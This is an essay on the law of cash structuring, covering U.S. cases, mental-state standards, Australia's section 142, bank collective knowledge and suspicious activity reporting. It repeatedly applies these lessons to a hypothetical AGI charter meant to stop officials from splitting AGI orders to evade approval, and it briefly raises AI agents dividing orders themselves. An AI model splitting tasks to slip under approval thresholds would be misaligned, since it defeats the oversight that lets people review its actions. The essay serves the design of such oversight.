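Prosecutors charged the Davenports with conspiracy, structuring, and ten further crimes, one for each deposit. The Seventh Circuit threw out those ten charges. Judge Posner pointed out that if every deposit were a crime, someone who split a sum into 100 deposits would be ten times as guilty as someone who split it into ten. More deposits may be harder for a bank to connect, but they leave more records and make the person's intent more obvious. He concluded that "the structuring itself, and not the individual deposit, is the unit of crime". The court left the couple's twelve-month sentences in place.

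This is easy to apply when a person starts with one pile of cash, but harder when the money keeps arriving, as it did for Robert Sperrazza, an anesthesiologist in Georgia. About every ten days in 2007 and 2008, he cashed a bundle of patients' and insurers' checks, often totaling more than $9,000 but never more than $10,000. He told a colleague that he did this to avoid reports to the tax authorities. A jury convicted him of tax evasion and structuring, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $870,238.99.

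The Eleventh Circuit rejected Sperrazza's argument that the government had to identify a larger transaction that he had broken up. The court required each count to include at least two transactions that together exceeded $10,000, but Sperrazza did not need to have held that much at one time. In the court's example, a man has $9,000 in checks and knows that more than $1,000 will arrive tomorrow. If he cashes the $9,000 today to avoid a report, he is structuring just as much as a man who has $18,000 and cashes half today and half tomorrow.

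Judge Rosenbaum read the law more narrowly, as covering only money that the defendant controlled as a sum above $10,000. She still voted to uphold the conviction, because on 28 days Sperrazza had cashed checks and deposited cash that together exceeded that amount.

When Sperrazza asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the government's lawyers conceded in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Ciraolo and colleagues, 2016) that the two structuring counts, one for each year, should have been a single count for the whole course of conduct. The error made no difference to his sentence, but it suggests that "one scheme" is a less definite unit than it sounds, if prosecutors can charge one course of conduct as two crimes because it spans two calendar years.

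An AGI charter would face the same problem. One official might divide a job of 200,000 profiles into 25 orders, in which case the whole job existed from the start. Another might ask for 8,000 profiles whenever a new list of names comes in, and keep every request small so that no other body hears of it. Judge Rosenbaum's reading would probably cover only the first official, while the majority's would cover both. The majority's reading is the better model for a charter, since an official who is gathering power gradually may never write down the whole job.

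### Penalties and prosecutions

Under the U.S. Code, the maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison and a fine. It rises to ten years and a doubled fine if the person structures while breaking another federal law, or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Before the 1986 reform, a willful violation of the reporting rules ordinarily carried at most one year in prison and a $1,000 fine, according to the statute as the First Circuit quoted it. The government can also seek the money, in some cases without convicting anyone.

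One of the two ways to incur the higher maximum penalty depends on a second threshold, with its own time window. A person avoids meeting that threshold by keeping the illegal activity below $100,000 in every 12-month period.

Convictions seem to be rare. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from a Syracuse University center that compiles federal enforcement records, showed four in fiscal year 2026 as of July, with less than three months of the year left. TRAC doesn't explain on the page how it classifies a case with several charges. If it counts a case only under the most important charge, someone like Sperrazza could appear under tax evasion instead of structuring. The figure also leaves out people whose structuring charge prosecutors dropped in a plea bargain.

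Suspicion of structuring, however, is very common. The FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, describes it in its examiners' manual as one of the crimes banks most often report suspecting. Four convictions are not enough to show whether the law deters people. It may lead some would-be structurers to give up, and prosecutors may use the evidence to bring other charges. But so few convictions suggest that a ban on splitting AGI orders shouldn't rely mainly on punishing people afterwards.

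### Should splitting be a crime?

The main argument for making splitting a crime is that people could otherwise avoid the reporting threshold by dividing a large transaction into smaller ones. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that criminals constantly need to hide, move and access their money, and so will look for weak points in the system. Supporters accept that the law reduces financial privacy, but think the harm done by laundering and the drug trade justifies it.

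Opponents can point to the two $10 checks. The Davenports argued that they had only avoided the reporting requirement, as a taxpayer might use a loophole, because most of their deposits needed no report. Posner replied that tax avoidance is lawful and money laundering is not. His reply is a little too quick, because the jury had convicted them of structuring, not money laundering. He was using "money launderers" to mean anyone who wants to turn suspicious or easily traced cash into something more discreet.

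Justice Blackmun gave a better answer in his dissent in the Supreme Court case. Tax law is full of thresholds that Congress uses to influence behavior, and people who plan around them don't defeat the law's purpose. A cash report exists only to provide information, so a person who prevents it defeats its purpose entirely. An approval rule for AGI is closer to the cash report, because it exists so that other people can consider an action first, and splitting the action prevents that.

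The crime is still strange in that each transaction is lawful on its own, and only the person's reason for separating them makes it a crime to do so. The concurring judge in *Anzalone* observed that, under the government's theory, a person could go to jail for buying one $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday instead of buying both on Monday. The purpose standard protects people who had some other reason, provided that investigators and juries can tell.

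Critics also object to the law's wording. The lawyer Courtney Linn wrote in the Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Sperrazza* (2016) that "structure" had proved difficult to define exactly, but thought that the result in Sperrazza's case should not trouble civil libertarians. Posner had defended the broad wording by arguing that too much precision "would merely open up a new set of loopholes". He also thought it hard to call the law unfairly vague when the government had to prove that the defendant knew the reporting rules and was deliberately evading them.

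Linn, who examined the crime in *Redefining the Bank Secrecy Act* (2010), also proposed ways to depend less on the threshold. Under these proposals, as described in *Plugging the Gaps in the U.S. Anti-Money Laundering System*, banks would record the identity of everyone who deposits cash, whatever the amount, and law enforcement would systematically review suspicious activity reports. The article describes the reforms as beneficial in the abstract but questions how they would work in practice and affect banks and businesses. Recording every order would be much easier in an AGI project, where orders already pass through software and the people placing them have accounts.

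## What a structurer must know and intend

The purpose standard is one of several tests Congress could have chosen for structuring. Others would have required prosecutors to prove less about the customer's state of mind, or to prove more, as they had to for eight months in 1994.

### Four possible rules

Three hypothetical customers each split up their cash. A baker deposits the takings in two parts because the till is full. A saver moves $9,000 a week out of a safe at home because she is afraid to carry more, but she cannot prove it. A gambler splits his cash to keep the bank from reporting it, but believes that this is legal. The table lists the rules from easiest to hardest for prosecutors.

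| What the prosecutor must prove | Baker | Saver | Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deposits add up to more than $10,000 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The pattern makes evasion a reasonable conclusion (Australia) | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| The customer knew of the reporting duty and meant to evade it (United States since September 1994) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| The customer also knew that splitting was illegal (the Supreme Court's rule of January 1994) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

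If structuring were a crime with no mental element, it would work like the aggregation rule but carry a prison sentence. Investigators wouldn't have to guess at motives, and nobody could avoid conviction by inventing an innocent explanation. But the baker could go to prison for innocent deposits that, under the aggregation rule, only require the bank to file a form. Justice Department lawyers told the Senate in 1986 that proof of purpose "shields innocent conduct from prosecution", and Justice Blackmun later quoted them in the Supreme Court.

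The same distinction would suit an AGI charter. A rule that only requires other bodies to approve an official's orders can ignore the official's motives, since an innocent official loses only some time. The charter needs to consider motives when breaking a rule can end a career or lead to prison.

### The gambler and the limousine

The gambler in the table resembles a real one, Waldemar Ratzlaf. One evening in October 1988, he lost so much at blackjack that he owed the High Sierra, a Nevada casino, $160,000. The casino gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. A casino official explained that the casino had to report cash above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks.

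The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to report large cash transactions too. At some of them, he and his wife asked for two checks, one each, but canceled when they heard that the bank would file a report. They bought eight checks for $9,500 each, all from different banks, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. A few weeks later, Ratzlaf gave three other people cash to buy more.

Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the reports and had meant to avoid them. He argued that the government also had to prove he knew that avoiding them was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that the government didn't have to prove this, the jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit agreed with the judge. Nine other federal appeals courts had taken the same view. Only the First Circuit had required more, in a 1993 case about real estate partners who were hiding cash from one partner's spouse, and it would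 still have allowed the conviction of a person who recklessly disregarded the law.

In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* depends largely on the word "willfully". The ban on structuring already required a purpose of evading the reports, but the penalty came from a separate section that covered all the reporting rules and applied to a person "willfully violating" them. If that purpose were enough for a conviction, "willfully" would add nothing. The government's lawyer conceded that the crime would be the same if the penalty section had never existed.

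Ginsburg also relied on lower-court decisions in other kinds of cases, such as those against banks that failed to file reports and travelers who carried undeclared cash across the border. Those courts had read "willfully" in the penalty section to require a purpose to disobey the law, and she saw no reason to give the word a weaker meaning for bank customers.

The government argued that splitting cash to avoid a report is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it must have a guilty mind. Ginsburg answered that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious" and described a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 in cash twice a week because one larger weekly deposit would trigger a report that might lead to a tax audit. The government admitted that it could prosecute the shopkeeper unless she had an exemption.

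Her other examples were the depositors who fear burglars or a former spouse. The burglary example came from a real case. An eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house had given someone cash, and the recipient deposited it in small amounts, partly for fear that news of the money would lead burglars to her.

Fairness supports Ginsburg's reading. Few people would guess that it is a crime to deposit their own lawful money in two parts, whereas most know without asking a lawyer that robbery is a crime. In 1988 Treasury proposed making banks tell cash customers about the ban, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

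Justice Blackmun's dissent began from the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. In his view, an act is normally willful if a person does it knowingly, even without knowing it is illegal. He also explained well why the bank cases were misleading. The courts in those cases seemed to require knowledge of illegality, but they were requiring knowledge of the reporting rule. If a bank knows it must file a report and fails to, it necessarily knows it is breaking the law, because the duty is its own. But a customer can know about the bank's duty without knowing that the law forbids customers to get around it.

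Blackmun added that nobody can be guilty of structuring without knowing that the government regulates large cash transactions, so structurers have had some warning. His suggestion that the shopkeeper might have legitimate business reasons for her deposits was less convincing, because in Ginsburg's example she was trying to avoid an audit.

Blackmun also predicted that the ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg replied that juries could infer that a defendant knew the law, just as they infer that a defendant knew about the reports.

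Events partly supported both of them. According to the Department of Justice, agents in completed investigations had generally not looked for evidence that the suspect knew splitting transactions was illegal, so prosecutors lost many pending cases. Because the ruling applied retroactively, people with older convictions also began asking courts to overturn them. In *United States v. Alston*, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the government conceded that it had not proved the knowledge the Supreme Court now required.

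Prosecutors could still meet the new test. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Simon* (1996), a licensed stockbroker had put more than $130,000 in cash into one account through 14 deposits at eight branches within about a week in 1989. The court held that a jury could infer from these efforts that he knew he was breaking the law. That inference is easier to draw about a stockbroker than about someone with little experience of banks, so Ginsburg's rule probably gave more protection to the people she was worried about than to professionals.

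### What prosecutors must prove now

Congress reversed the result with a law that took effect on September 23, 1994. It gave structuring its own penalty clause and left out "willfully". The Second Circuit's *United States v. Macpherson* (2005) lists what prosecutors now have to prove: that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. They no longer have to show that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Under this rule, both Ratzlaf and Ginsburg's shopkeeper would be guilty.

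The argument for the present rule is that it targets people who deliberately deprive the government of information, and doesn't reward those who avoid learning the law. The drawback is that the shopkeeper can become a felon without suspecting it. An AGI project could avoid most of this problem by having its ordering software show the ban on splitting to every official who places an order. Treasury decided not to do this for bank customers. Few officials could then plausibly say they had never heard of the ban.

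Congress removed "willfully" only from the structuring offense. Williams argued in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the Supreme Court's demanding test might well spread to other financial crimes defined with the word. The Ninth Circuit's jury-instruction guide, *Willfully*, shows that the word's meaning still varies by offense. Prosecutors must prove that someone who lied to a federal agency knew that lying was unlawful, but they need not prove that someone who sold unregistered securities knew the sale was unlawful. A charter should therefore omit the word and state exactly what an official must have known to be in violation.

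A prosecution can still fail if the government can't prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty. In a Sixth Circuit case that the Second Circuit discusses, a man named Baydoun brought $16,700 to a bank. The teller said she would have to fill out a "form" for a deposit above $10,000, so he deposited $3,000 and brought the rest in small amounts over the next two days. The teller hadn't told him that the form was a report to the government, so he might only have wanted to avoid paperwork, and the Sixth Circuit found no evidence of a crime.

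### Proving purpose without a confession

Structurers seldom explain themselves, so juries usually have to infer a defendant's purpose from what he did. William MacPherson, a New York City police officer, deposited $258,100 in cash at three banks between September 2000 and January 2001. He made 32 deposits, none above $10,000, and 23 of them were between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days in October and November he went to all three banks and deposited $9,000 at each.

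The government never claimed the money came from crime. A person injured at one of MacPherson's rental properties had sued him for $2.5 million, and he had apparently been keeping the cash out of reach until the case settled. He had no obvious reason to avoid reports after that. The trial judge found too little evidence of what MacPherson knew and intended and set aside the jury's guilty verdict, but the Second Circuit restored it.

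The court held that a pattern of transactions can be enough on its own to prove both knowledge and intent. MacPherson already had the cash and could have deposited it in one visit. Instead he took the trouble to make 32 deposits, which needed an explanation. The court quoted an earlier judgment that called coincidence in a similar case "unlikely, to the point of absurdity". It found separate evidence that he knew about the reports. He had made four withdrawals of $40,000 to $80,000 in 1998 and 1999, and the bank had reported each one. A bank manager testified that she always filled out the report form with the customer sitting across the desk.

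The amounts don't have to be close to $10,000. In an older Second Circuit case, the defendant and his associates spent $117,000 in cash on $1,000 money orders at numerous banks over a month. He argued that someone who knew the threshold would have bought larger ones. The court accepted that the jury could have believed him, but held that jurors could also reasonably infer he was avoiding the reports.

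A sudden change in behavior can be stronger evidence of intent than the amounts involved. Gibbons asked his bank for a single check for more than $52,000. After the bank told him it had to report currency transactions above $10,000, he asked instead for six checks, each below that amount. Six checks were more trouble to cash than one, and the court could see no reason for the change except to avoid the report. Gibbons said he was hiding the money from his ex-wife, not the government, but the court considered this irrelevant.

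Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, also changed how he withdrew cash after talking with a bank. In 2010 he agreed to pay $3.5 million to a person he had wronged decades earlier, partly as compensation and partly to keep the matter secret. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, he made fifteen cash withdrawals of $50,000 each between June 2010 and April 2012. Bank representatives asked him about them that April, and in July he began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time. By December 2014 he had made at least 106 of these smaller withdrawals, totaling $952,000, or about $9,000 each on average.

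Hastert was still handing over the money in bundles of $50,000, and later $100,000. The payments gave him no reason to make small withdrawals, since he had to combine the cash before each meeting. An official who splits an order to an AGI might leave similar evidence. If the profiles from 25 separate orders all end up in one database, the official will need to explain why he or she didn't issue one order instead.

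When FBI agents questioned Hastert, he told them he was keeping the cash in a safe place. He pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015, and the government agreed to drop a charge of lying to the agents. "I didn't want them to know how I intended to spend the money," he told the judge, according to VICE News' *Former House Speaker Dennis Hastert Pleads Guilty in Hush Money Case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement by the United States Attorney’s Office* gives his sentence as 15 months in prison.

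### When the pattern misleads

The inference failed in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Taylor* (2016). Dewey Taylor owned a liquor store in Buffalo that took payment in cash. A jury convicted him of joining a cocaine conspiracy and of seven counts of structuring. Each structuring count concerned a day when he made two or three deposits totaling more than $10,000, such as $9,800 into the store's account and $1,000 into his own.

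The court upheld the cocaine conviction but found that no rational jury could have convicted Taylor of structuring. He had usually made both deposits with the same teller within seconds or minutes of each other, which would be a poor way to hide their total. The credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and report them, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Taylor believed otherwise.

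Taylor had also made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000 during the same twenty months. Two were for $10,100, an amount that someone trying to avoid reports could easily have reduced. On appeal, the government suggested that the large deposits were the store's income and the split ones were drug money, but it had never presented this theory to the jury.

The seven split deposits look suspicious on their own but much less so alongside the other deposits. Investigators who search a long record for small transactions will find some, but they may leave out the transactions that explain them. For the same reason, people reviewing an official's orders to an AGI would need the whole log, including any large orders that the official openly submitted for approval.

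Yulia Abair's case was more difficult. She had emigrated from Russia and needed cash from the sale of her Moscow apartment to buy a house in Indiana. According to Justia's *United States v. Abair* (2014), Citibank refused to transfer the money because her accounts were in different names. Over two weeks she withdrew $6,400 a day from cash machines, the most they allowed, and made deposits of $6,400 to $9,800 at her local bank. The bank posted a Saturday deposit together with one made on the Tuesday after a holiday, and the total was large enough to trigger a report.

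Tax agents testified that Abair had shown in an unrecorded interview that she knew about the reporting rules. Abair, who was not fluent in English, said she learned of them only after making the deposits, when she asked why the bank wanted identification. She said she had chosen the amounts by how much cash would fit in her purse. The daily limit explains why she didn't arrive with the full price of a house. It doesn't fully explain the larger deposits, because she must have saved more than one day's cash for them and still stopped short of $10,000.

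The jury convicted her, but the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had let the prosecutor ask prejudicial questions about her tax and financial aid forms, not because the pattern was too weak. The Indiana Lawyer's *Judges order new trial for woman who withdrew, deposited cash from ATMs* reports that the judges were divided. So the courts never settled what her deposits proved, and I doubt the bank records alone could have.

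### Australia's "reasonable to conclude" test

This uncertainty is less of an obstacle for prosecutors in Australia. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 142 Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act* sets out the offense under this 2006 law, which involves two or more transactions that are too small to report. The court considers how the person conducted them and any explanation the person gave. The person is guilty if it would be "reasonable to conclude" that they arranged the transactions that way to avoid a report, unless they prove that avoiding a report was not their sole or dominant purpose.

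In practice, section 142 differs from American law mainly when a jury finds an innocent reason as likely as a guilty one. An American jury must then acquit. Under section 142, a suspicious pattern can mean that the defendant has to prove the innocent reason, and a defendant who can't may go to prison.

The argument for this approach is that the defendant knows why they split the money and the prosecutor doesn't. If a trader makes small deposits because an insurance policy limits how much cash staff may carry, the trader can produce the policy. The argument against it is that many honest people have no such evidence. Abair could have told an Australian court about her purse, but it is hard to see how she could have proved it.

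The Australian rule is more lenient than the American one in one respect. A shopkeeper who makes small deposits mainly because she fears robbery, and is also glad to avoid the report, has a defense under section 142 because avoiding the report was not her dominant purpose. She might still be guilty in the United States.

Australian judges may also have narrowed the gap. LEAP, a legal software company, summarizes a 1999 New South Wales appeal about an earlier version of the offense. The court accepted that "reasonable to conclude" describes what a jury may infer from objective facts, but it also approved directions telling jurors to determine the accused's own purpose. The trial judge had told them to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the conclusion was reasonable, which the appeal court thought more generous to the accused than necessary.

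The Australian test seems too harsh for sending a bank customer to prison, but it could work well for suspending an official's access to an AGI. The official chose a powerful position, can record a reason with each order, and would lose some authority rather than their liberty. If suspension required proof of what the official privately intended, it could come too late to help.

### What a company knows

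A bank can also commit a crime by willfully failing to report, and its knowledge may be spread among many employees. The 1994 amendment didn't remove "willfully" from that offense, although the Department of Justice says the word should arguably require only knowledge of the reporting rules.

The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). James McDonough was a regular customer of the bank's Prudential branch in Boston. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984 he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank had to report each withdrawal but filed nothing until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury demanded its records.

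The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew from their work. Under this collective-knowledge doctrine, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but acquitted McDonough and found two former head tellers not guilty of helping the bank break the law.

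The bank objected that the instruction let the jury convict it for poor internal communications. That is negligence, and the crime required a willful violation. The objection has some force, because if no employee ever connects the facts, nobody has decided to break the law, and it is odd to say that the company has.

The First Circuit replied that large companies routinely divide information among their staff. Without the doctrine, a company could plead ignorance of facts its employees had collected, simply because no single person had all of them. The court called the instruction both proper and necessary. This reply is most persuasive when a company could easily have combined the information, and least persuasive when the employees had no reason to talk to one another.

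Adding up what employees knew was not enough to convict the bank. The jury also had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees had speculated that he was a bookmaker. In August 1984, while the branch still had time to file on the latest withdrawal, investigators told it that the withdrawals were reportable, and the bank did nothing for nine months. With this evidence, prosecutors could probably have argued their case without adding up employees' knowledge.

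An AGI project would need the doctrine more, since the official placing the orders may have some say in which desk receives each one. The doctrine would not settle whose intent counts when AI agents place or divide the orders themselves. The charter would also need something like the flagrant indifference requirement, because otherwise a clerk's supervisor could be punished for failing to connect two entries that nobody had any reason to compare.

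## Reports of suspicious activity

A customer who deposits $9,000 in cash twice a week never triggers a CTR, so investigators will probably learn about him only if his bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR). Because filing a SAR depends on the bank's judgment, the customer can't look up an amount that will keep him from being reported.

### When a bank must report

A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when one or more transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN issued jointly with four other regulators. The same rule applies to suspicions that the money comes from crime or that the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose.

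Unlike the CTR threshold, the $5,000 floor isn't limited to transactions made in one business day. Four deposits of $2,000 spread over a month could meet it if they look like parts of one plan. A customer can't keep $45,000 below the floor by splitting it, because the bank adds up transactions that seem related.

A bank *knows* about evasion if the customer tells a teller that he wants no report. It *suspects* evasion if an employee studies the deposits and thinks evasion is the likely explanation. It *has reason to suspect* evasion if the facts it holds would make a sensible banker suspicious, even if no employee was. This last standard is stricter than the aggregation rule, which depends on what the bank knows. An AGI charter could use the stricter standard to remove the incentive to keep logs separate.

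The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of first detecting those facts. The duty to report doesn't require the bank to stop the deposits in the meantime. The customer who deposits $9,000 twice a week could deposit about $75,000 more before the first deadline.

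The bank must not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. A bank may therefore ask where the cash came from, or say that it is closing an account because of suspicious activity. FinCEN accepts that a customer who knows the rules may guess from this that a report was filed.

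Under section 5318(g)(3) of title 31, a customer also can't win damages from a bank for reporting him to the government or for failing to tell him about the report. Without this protection, a bank might not report its richest customers, who can best afford to sue.

The staff of an AGI project would need protection from dismissal more than from lawsuits, since the official they report may be their boss. Secrecy would also be harder to keep than at a bank, which has thousands of employees whom a customer never meets. An official whose orders go through three people could easily work out who reported him.

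### One customer's deposits, from alert to investigator

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop deposits $14,000 in cash, and the teller fills out a CTR. Over the next five weeks, he makes ten deposits of $9,000 each. The bank's monitoring software sends an alert to an analyst.

The analyst looks for evidence that distinguishes evasion from ordinary business. The shop may always have taken in about $18,000 a week, and its insurance policy may limit the cash it can keep overnight. But if the owner used to make one large deposit a week and switched to two small ones right after the CTR, the change needs an explanation, and the analyst can ask him for one.

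The analyst may also ask other banks whether he has been depositing cash there. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered institutions share information to identify money laundering. This partly fills the gap left by the aggregation rule, which only combines deposits made at the same bank. In fiscal year 2025, only about 65,000 of 4.8 million SARs mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

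If the owner's answers don't convince the bank, it files a SAR with FinCEN. The form includes a narrative, in which the analyst can set out the dates, the earlier CTR and the owner's explanation. "The SARs that tell a story are the most impactful," says Maisha Horton, a federal investigator in Atlanta, in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*. She adds that a form with only "suspected money laundering" written on it helps very little.

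The report then enters FinCEN's database, where an agent may find it by searching for the owner's name. A SAR Review Team may also consider it. According to the IRS (2026), its criminal investigators lead or take part in these teams in 94 federal court districts. The members meet regularly, choose reports worth pursuing and assign each lead to an agency. An agent who pursued this report would want the shop's tax returns, the bank's records and an interview with the owner, because a SAR is not itself proof of a crime.

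If the deposits continue, the bank may follow FinCEN's optional schedule for repeat reports. A bank that detected the pattern on day 0 and filed on day 30 would review the next 90 days and file again by day 150.

### How many reports there are and who uses them

FinCEN counted 4.3 million SARs filed in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. Institutions also filed 21.5 million CTRs in 2025. The ten largest filers submitted about 45 percent of the SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

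Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also uses FinCEN's data but counts 4.1 million reports for 2025, about 2.2 million of them from banks and credit unions. Forvis Mazars calls the 4.1 million total a record, although FinCEN's own total for 2022 is higher. The two series evidently count different things, so a trend should be based on only one of them.

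The share of SARs that concerns structuring is harder to determine. FinCEN publishes counts by type of activity, but one report can cite several types, so the counts add up to more than the number of reports. Examiners consider structuring one of the most reported crimes, but it isn't among the four most common reasons for filing in 2024 listed by Thomson Reuters: doubts about the source of funds, transactions without a lawful purpose, check fraud and suspicious transfers. The form divides structuring among several boxes, which may lower the rank of each.

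The best evidence on how investigators use these reports comes from the IRS's criminal investigators, in *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. Its percentages are easy to misread because several have different denominators.

| Figure for fiscal year 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 11.7% | IRS criminal investigations that began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act |
| 89.3% and 9.2% | Shares of those report-initiated investigations that began with a SAR and with a CTR |
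| 79.7% and 66.8% | IRS investigations whose main subject appeared in a SAR and in a CTR, whether or not the report helped |
| 38.8% | The FBI's active investigations of complex financial crime with a link to a SAR or CTR |

The agency's figures seem to imply that it opened about 2,560 investigations, though it doesn't state the total. If so, some 270 began with a SAR and fewer than 30 with a CTR. Since institutions file more than four CTRs for every SAR, each SAR was roughly 40 times as likely as a CTR to start an investigation. This is a strong argument for having people make judgments as well as add up cash, though the figures cover only one agency and only the first lead in each investigation.

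The figures in the third row of the table are weaker evidence. A restaurant owner under investigation for tax evasion will probably have CTRs on file simply because restaurants deposit cash. It is also unclear what the 79.7 percent is a share of, since the IRS applies it to all investigations and FinCEN only to those with at least one report. The IRS adds that cases with reports had a 98 percent conviction rate, but without the rate for cases that had none, this doesn't show that the reports made a difference.

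Wider surveys find heavy use of the reports but don't measure results. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72 percent of personnel at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include CTRs and other forms as well as SARs, in investigations. More than 85 percent of federal law enforcement offices could search the database directly, compared with only 1 percent of local agencies, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91 percent of about 1,400 users called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make the results less useful.

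Two other GAO reports help explain why better evidence is scarce. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't collect data on how they use SARs or how SARs affect cases. GAO's earlier *Bank Secrecy Act* report on feedback found that Treasury and some agencies did measure outcomes, such as how many SARs led to investigations, but didn't consistently share the results with banks. An analyst can therefore write SARs for years without learning which ones mattered. An AGI project could avoid this by requiring reviewers to report the outcome to the staff who flagged a set of orders.

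### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious activity reports (SARs), because regulators may fine them for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), later published in a law and economics journal (Takáts 2011). He mentions a false report about the former presidential candidate Bob Dole.

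The model makes five main assumptions:

- The bank can tell the government only "suspicious" or nothing, and can't pass on everything it knows.
- The government fines the bank only for laundering that it didn't report and that the government later prosecutes.
- The bank is never certain whether a transfer is laundering.
- The bank has to do two costly things, which are to examine transfers and to write reports.
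- Nobody can check afterwards how suspicious a transfer looked at the time.

In a numerical example of the model, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering. The bank can examine each transfer, and its judgment is right 90 percent of the time. It will find 180 transfers suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are innocent. The other 820 will look clean, although ten of them are laundering.

If the bank reports only the 180, each report has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it reports all 1,000, each has a 10 percent chance, a figure the government knew before reading any of the reports.

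The bank's choice depends on a simple comparison. It reports a transfer when

*q × i × F > c*,

where *q* is the chance that the transfer is laundering, *i* is the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody reported, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of a report. Let *i* be 2 percent and *c* be $100.

With a fine of $50,000, not reporting a suspicious-looking transfer costs the bank $500 on average (50 percent × 2 percent × $50,000), and not reporting a clean-looking one costs about $12. The bank therefore reports only the suspicious-looking transfers, which is what the government wants. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting a clean-looking transfer costs about $244, so the bank reports everything. It starts doing so when the fine reaches $410,000.

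A fine can also be too small to make a bank examine transfers. If examining a transfer costs $18, the bank will do it only if the fine is at least $20,000.

Over-reporting adds paperwork and reduces prosecutions. In this example, when the bank reports selectively, the government does best to investigate the reports hard, and it catches about 74 of the 100 laundering transfers. When the bank reports everything, each report justifies much less effort, and the government catches about 16, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing. As fines increase, prosecutions rise and then fall. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics on which tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

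He concludes that regulators should lower fines that are too high, and could promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines. They could also charge a fee for each report, so that banks file more selectively, and return the money to the industry as a whole. In his view, fines should even fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more anyway, and a bank that faces both more investigation and higher fines will report everything.

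In the model's example, if software cut the cost of a report below $2.50, no fine would make the bank report selectively, because any fine large enough to make it examine transfers would also make it report all of them. Software that receives orders for an AGI could flag a suspicious pattern at almost no cost, so its operators would need some reason not to flag everything. Reviewers could limit how many flags they accept each week, or score each desk on how many of its flags are worth reading.

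### Does the evidence fit the model?

Takáts tested his theory against American data from about 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The average yearly increase in filings by banks and similar institutions more than doubled after 2001. But federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

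The figures fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Prosecutors had new priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The prosecution data also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so a SAR that led to a fraud conviction would not appear. Takáts acknowledges that the evidence is scattered and offers his recommendations as suggestions for debate.

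Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections, using detailed official data on the number and quality of reports. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would predict.

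This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. Italian banks may not have reached that point. But the finding does mean that a rise in filings alone is not evidence that banks are submitting needless reports.

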